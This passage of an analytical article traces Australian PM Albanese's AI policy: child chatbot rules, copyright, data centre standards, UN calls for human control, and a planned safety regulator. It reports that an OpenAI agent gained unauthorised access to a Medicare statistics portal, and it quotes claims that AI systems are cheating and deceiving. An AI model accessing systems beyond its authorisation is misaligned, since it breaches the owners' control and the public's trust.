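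They were there to release a draft of the Digital Duty of Care, a law that would require online services to identify and reduce the risks in their products. It covers illegal material for all users and, for children, some legal material, such as pornography and content that promotes eating disorders. Albanese spoke mostly about social media feeds and penalties of more than A$100 million. Twelve days later he asked technology companies to support his online safety and AI rules, according to CNA's *Australian PM seeks big tech backing for internet safety, AI rules* (2026).

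Chaney's amendment, which the government supported, requires services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'* linked the bill to a speech Albanese gave on 27 October, the day before the House of Representatives passed it. Children may still use chatbots (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*), so the TechRadar headline overstates the amendment. Parliament passed the law in November (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*), and its specific protections for young people cover everyone under 18 (Telecompaper, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*).

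Australia has not applied the social media model to chatbots. A 14-year-old may not have an Instagram account but may talk to a chatbot, provided the company has made it safe enough. That seems sensible for a product that can also help with homework, but it is harder to enforce than an age limit, because the regulator will have to decide when a friendly chatbot has started to simulate intimacy. That is much less clear than a user's age, which companies can check, though imperfectly.

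### Propaganda and disinformation

Albanese treats disinformation as a matter for the security agencies. In Sydney he said, without giving an example, that extremist groups and state actors were already using AI to make propaganda aimed at young people and to spread disinformation against democracies. He said the Deputy Prime Minister and the Home Affairs minister were working on the problem with their agencies and Australia's Five Eyes partners.

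Albanese was more careful in September, when a journalist asked whether the Digital Duty of Care would let regulators police misinformation. "It's not about censorship," he said, and Wells "emphatically" ruled that out. Asked later about online radicalisation, he said there was "no question" that "bad faith actors" had pushed material to undermine social cohesion, and that the government would consider the implications.

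These answers are compatible, but they leave a large gap. The law covers the promotion of terrorism, so it can apply to some extremist propaganda. It does not cover a false but lawful political video made cheaply with AI and aimed at adults. Albanese has called that kind of disinformation a threat but has not proposed a public rule against it, and any such rule would invite the accusation of censorship that he was trying to avoid.

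### Creative work

On copyright, Albanese moved from general support for artists to an unusually strong demand in less than a year. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, suggested a copyright exception for "text and data mining", which means copying large amounts of material for computer analysis. The exception would have let companies train AI on Australian books and journalism without permission. Artists and media companies were furious.

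At a press conference in Melbourne, Albanese called AI "complex", said it was "good there's debate about it, but copyright and intellectual property is important", and added that his government supported the arts. The Guardian's *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI* (2025), which quotes him, also includes firmer statements from others in his party. Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer, said the government had no plans to change copyright law, and the Labor senator Tony Sheldon wrote that "we will not compromise our copyright laws". Albanese's quoted remarks are sympathetic to artists but don't reject the copyright exception.

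In July 2026 he said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI "without the artist's control", including control over the price. He added, "Anything less, is theft." That position rules out the exception. It also rules out a compromise in which companies could use any work by paying artists a fee set by law, because artists could not refuse or set their own price.

AI companies object that they can't realistically negotiate with every rights holder. Sarah Ferguson put this to Albanese on *7.30* and asked if he was telling companies like Anthropic to do that. He said, "Well, that's exactly right," but then began to soften his answer, saying that in music there were "a number of major operators". When Ferguson pointed out that there were also individuals, he agreed and said he wanted to protect their interests. She asked whether he would let Anthropic walk away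 over copyright, and he said only that he was confident Australia would attract investment.

His remark about music points to the usual solution, collective licensing. A body such as APRA AMCOS, which represents composers and songwriters, can license many works in one deal. This would meet much of the companies' objection. It would also help with the opposite complaint, which Hamish MacDonald raised on ABC Sydney, that artists "just don't stand a chance" in negotiations with huge companies, because a company can do without one songwriter more easily than without all of them. The drawback is that members don't each set their own price, as Albanese had promised they would. He could keep most of the promise by letting artists choose whether to join, though the companies would still have to deal with everyone who stayed out.

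In *Radio interview*, Albanese told MacDonald that using property without consent and payment was "a form of theft". When MacDonald asked whether the law would need to change, Albanese said that was "one of the things that we're going to examine". If existing law already forbids the copying, artists mainly need a way to enforce it, but otherwise "theft" is a moral judgement until Parliament acts.

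Copyright law generally governs only copying within a country's own borders. A strict rule on training in Australia could therefore encourage companies to train elsewhere, while Albanese wants them to train their best models in Australia. A rule for every model sold in Australia would avoid that problem, but would be much harder to enforce against a company that did its copying in the United States. Albanese didn't say in either interview which kind of rule he had in mind.

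Dean Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, welcomed the absence of an exception for AI training but warned against treating creative work as something "to be settled quickly and cheaply". Owen Whittle of West Australian Music asked, "What happens to work which has already been stolen?", and whether companies would have to remove it or pay compensation (Greene, Richardson and Rintoul, *Anthony Albanese vows to protect Australian creatives from having work ripped off*). Albanese's promise was about future training, and removing a song from a finished model is far harder than deleting a file. In November, The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) still listed copyright among the government's unresolved disputes over AI.

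## From voluntary expectations to binding rules

Albanese's government proposed binding rules for AI almost two years before he argued for them himself. In September 2024 Husic launched a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for organisations that build or use AI in high-risk settings. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, he called AI probably "one of the most complex policy challenges" facing governments anywhere.

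The guardrails never became law, and the National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mostly on laws Australia already had. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) listed the plan's key parts as retraining workers, investing in data centres, sharing productivity gains and criminalising abuse such as deepfakes. Ayres described the plan as "focused on capturing the economic opportunities of AI", sharing them and keeping Australians safe. Albanese left most of the public argument over both policies to his ministers, so neither is good evidence of his own view. In March 2026 the government added non-binding "expectations" for large data centres.

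By June the ABC's investigative program *Four Corners* was examining the accusation that the government had taken a "hands-off" approach to regulating AI. ABC News (2026) pointed out that Amodei and Nadella had both visited in April, when the economy was flat and the government badly needed investment. Nadella met Albanese and announced that Microsoft would spend A$25 billion. The timing explains why people suspected the government of going easy on the companies to get their money, though it doesn't prove that the government did so.

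### The standards and the Office of AI

Albanese in effect replied in his University of Sydney speech on 15 July. He said the March expectations would become part of the Australian Standards for AI, which would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Rintoul's *Anthony Albanese’s artificial intelligence pivot to aggressive government regulation* described this as a shift away from waiting for technology companies to regulate themselves.

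But Albanese's standards covered different ground from Husic's guardrails. Husic wanted to regulate how organisations build and use AI where it could do serious harm, whereas Albanese's most detailed rules were about the buildings. Under the speech and the Albanese media release of the same day, companies that run large new data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
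- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, using new renewable generation and "firming", which means batteries or other backup for when there is little sun or wind
- cut their power use when the grid needs it
- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure
- build in suitable places, where they don't compete with new housing.

The standards would also protect creative work, but by September Albanese had not ruled out a system that would allow AI training on artists' work unless they opted out, according to The Queenslander's *Albanese to advocate AI slowdown calls to Trump at UN* (2026).

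On *7.30*, Ferguson asked Albanese whether he could guarantee that Australians' power bills would not rise as some Americans' had. "Yes," he said, "and that's the point of having Australian standards". That is a strong promise to make before anyone has written the rules. A data centre can supply as much energy as it uses over a year and still draw heavily on the grid on a windless winter evening, when power is scarce and expensive. The duty to cut power use, which is in the release but not the speech, may do more for household bills than making data centres "net-generators, not net-users", as Albanese's slogan has it.

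Ferguson also asked who would make sure that a data centre did not exceed its energy or water limits. Albanese said the limits would be a condition of approval. That could stop a bad project from starting, but somebody would still have to measure its energy and water use for years afterwards, and Albanese did not say who would do this.

The Office of AI opened on the day of the speech. Until then, Albanese said, the government had dealt with AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He compared the office to the coordinated approaches that earlier governments had developed for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. The office coordinates the design of the standards and the work of ministers, but it is not a regulator. Albanese told Ferguson that the decisions would still be made "in the Cabinet Room".

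### Why he rejected a pause

Hours before Albanese spoke in Sydney, New York put a one-year moratorium on building new data centres. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, noted growing calls for Australia to do the same. Albanese said a pause was impossible and added, "Nor would we want to."

Albanese is probably right that Australia cannot pause AI, since nearly all the leading developers are elsewhere. But New York had paused data centres, which is much easier. A government can refuse planning permission for a year, and his claim that Australia can "set the terms" depends on that power. A better argument against a moratorium is that the companies would go to another country and Australia would lose its chance to bargain. He came close to making this argument when he said the world was looking to Australia but "won't wait for us".

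He refused to legislate against every possible risk, partly to avoid losing investment and partly to act quickly. He wanted to learn from other countries and deal with problems "in real time", without officials having to consider every modification. The point about speed is a good one, because it is hard to write a detailed law for models that change every few months. But it also supports having a regulator that can update the rules, which he did not propose in July.

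### What he means by social licence

Albanese often says AI needs a "social licence". The phrase comes from mining, where it means the local acceptance a project needs in addition to its legal permits. On *7.30* he said a government builds social licence by dealing with people's legitimate concerns "in an open, frank, and clear way", and being clear about the benefits of investment and the obligations that come with it.

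Ferguson told Albanese that Husic considered the term "social licence" almost meaningless for a technology as powerful as AI. "Well, it's not at all," Albanese replied. "The fact is that social licence is what companies want." When she said it also required regulation, he answered that he was already regulating, and that Husic "wouldn't be familiar" with the plan because it had gone through Cabinet.

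The remark about Cabinet was a put-down and did not address Husic's objection. Regulation is a better answer, but only to the concerns the rules cover, which in July were mainly electricity bills, water, land and copyright. Husic was talking about the power of the technology itself, which the standards barely covered.

Albanese also used the term inconsistently. On television he described social licence as something the public gives once it is satisfied, but in the speech he said "we can determine AI's social licence", with "we" apparently meaning the government or the country. In the release, Charlton called for a "clear and enforceable social licence". A licence that a government can determine and enforce is just an ordinary licence. The public can still refuse to accept a project that meets every rule, as the hundreds of objections to the Queensland data centre suggest.

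Albanese used the same phrase when he spoke to the Business Council on 25 August. According to MLex, he said Australia had to protect social licence while attracting AI companies.

### The National Cabinet agreement

The next day he took the plan to National Cabinet. He needed the states because they and local councils grant many of the planning approvals. He had told Ferguson that without a national approach, companies would play the states off against each other for bigger incentives, as the organisers of sporting events do.

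In the communique *Meeting of National Cabinet*, Albanese, Minns and the other state and territory leaders agreed that governments need to manage the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land. The federal government would work with the states on "consistent mandatory standards" for all three, and intended to legislate in early 2027. Three of the eight state and territory leaders who signed headed conservative governments, so support went beyond Labor.

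The leaders agreed on an approach, but not on any figure for energy or water. The federal law will set minimum requirements and "complement, not duplicate" state planning processes. The requirements should stop a state from attracting a data centre by ignoring its water use. They would not obviously stop the state from offering cheap land or a tax break, so they only partly solve the problem Albanese described to Ferguson.

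### Criticism from both sides

Opposition Leader Angus Taylor accused Albanese of trying to wrap AI and its productivity benefits in bureaucracy, according to The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*. Albanese answered that the standards would "enhance our appeal to international investors" because companies would get faster approvals and a simpler way to show compliance. Whether he is right depends on how the federal and state systems interact. The communique's wording suggests that developers will have to satisfy both.

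Greens senator David Shoebridge had the opposite worry, that Labor would put big technology companies ahead of ordinary Australians, and he called for an independent AI regulator. Albanese had no such body to offer in July. The Office of AI is part of his department, and Cabinet makes the decisions.

The plan was weakest on safety. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) summarised the concerns the plan would address as copyright, education, the workforce and energy. In the speech, Albanese mentioned cybersecurity as an industry in which Australia could lead. He also spoke about propaganda and about chatbots and children, but not about testing powerful models or requiring companies to report when one misbehaves. The release did mention the new AI Safety Institute and a promised list of consumer safety priorities.

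His assistant minister, Charlton, has been much more direct. In a speech about the institute, he said AI systems were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and that the time to act was while this was "still confined to the testing lab". By the time Albanese gave his Sydney speech, this behaviour had spread beyond the lab, though the government did not yet know.

### The Medicare breach

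On 24 September 2026, in New York, Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a government portal for Medicare statistics, reaching both public and non-public files. Investigators had found no sign that it had accessed personal information or that the wider network was compromised, but their investigation was continuing.

Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". He had rung Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to express "extreme concern", and said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI reported it twelve weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

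The government was also slow. By Albanese's own account, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five days to pass the email on to the national cyber security centre, and the responsible minister heard about it only at the end of the following week. When a journalist asked how long the email had sat in the mailbox, Albanese went on to the next date in the timeline. A few days matter much less than twelve weeks, but they suggest officials had no established way of handling such a report.

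Albanese ordered an urgent review, led by his department, to examine whether existing processes could deal with cyber incidents involving AI and to consider new laws. He referred the breach to a parliamentary committee on AI and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police. He said AI posed "significant risks" and that Australia needed "guardrails to protect our way of life". Husic had also used the word "guardrails" for his abandoned proposal two years earlier.

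### Safeguards and human control at the United Nations

Albanese, who was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, had begun pressing for international rules before he told the public about the breach. On 20 September, in an ABC interview reported in Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026), he called the United States and China "the big two giants" and said he wanted them to cooperate. He said Trump would act in American interests, but that everyone also needed "to act in the interests of humanity".

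The next day he and 21 other leaders and ministers signed a joint statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge its risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

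Neither the United States nor China signed. Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", and Albanese said he would argue for "appropriate safeguards" with him in private as well as in public. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reported that Albanese was also using his record on AI and social media in Australia's campaign for a seat on the UN Security Council.

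The statement Albanese signed calls for testing and oversight, not slower development, though Altman and Amodei were calling for a slowdown at the time. Some headlines from that week, such as The Queenslander's *Albanese at odds with Trump on calls to slow down AI* (2026), suggest that he had come to support one. In his General Assembly speech, as quoted in The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026), he said AI was developing at a "furious pace" but that "we can't ignore AI or prevent it", which is close to what he had said in July about a pause.

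He did, however, begin to talk about control. His clearest statement came at the press conference on the Medicare breach: "Put simply, humans must remain in control." Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) also reported that he had called for a US-China pact, similar to a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to ensure that humans "remain in control".

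These remarks imply that humans could lose control of AI, and the comparison with nuclear weapons implies that the consequences could be very serious, but Albanese did not say either explicitly. He did not mention catastrophe or human extinction in his Sydney speech or in his statement on the breach, and no such warning from him turned up in the coverage of his week at the UN or of his November announcement. The nuclear comparison also has limits because, although large data centres are hard to hide from inspectors, as enrichment plants are, a finished model is a file that somebody can copy.

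### The November plan for a regulator

On 10 November Albanese released the review's recommendations and announced that Australia would have an AI safety regulator to enforce standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country. According to Xinhua, companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Those that failed to comply would face significant penalties.

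*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), from the American network ABC News, added that companies would have to identify and manage serious risks. They would also have to report incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

These duties fit the Medicare breach fairly well. OpenAI's researchers were using an internal model, so a rule that applied only when a company releases a product might not have covered it. Security controls during development would cover such a model, and a reporting deadline would address the twelve-week delay. The plan also overlaps heavily with the statement Albanese had signed in September, although that statement called for testing before deployment, while the reported outline of the Australian rules includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify when it must happen.

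The plan is also consistent with his refusal to legislate for every risk, because Parliament can impose a duty to test, secure and report without predicting what a model will do. Albanese said the law needed to "get ahead of" a fast-changing world and in some cases catch up with it.

Albanese twice called Australia a "first mover", which is too generous. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, secure them and report serious incidents. Australia may end up with a stricter law or a more specialised regulator, but it would not be the first to impose these duties.

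The announcement gave Shoebridge part of what he had asked for. The regulator's independence from ministers depends on legislation the government has yet to introduce. The penalties are also undecided, and The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) described the government as trying to strike a difficult balance between punishing companies for poor safety and keeping their investment. A small fine would mean little to a company planning to spend billions, while a very large one would test Albanese's claim that strict rules attract investment.

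Albanese said the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. At least some of them were only to "consider" a measure, so accepting them did not commit the government to adopting it. He had now promised one such measure, mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, but not another, criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

The Office of AI and the AI Safety Institute exist, but the regulator, its penalties and the data centre duties are still plans. When Albanese made the announcement, it was not clear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law.
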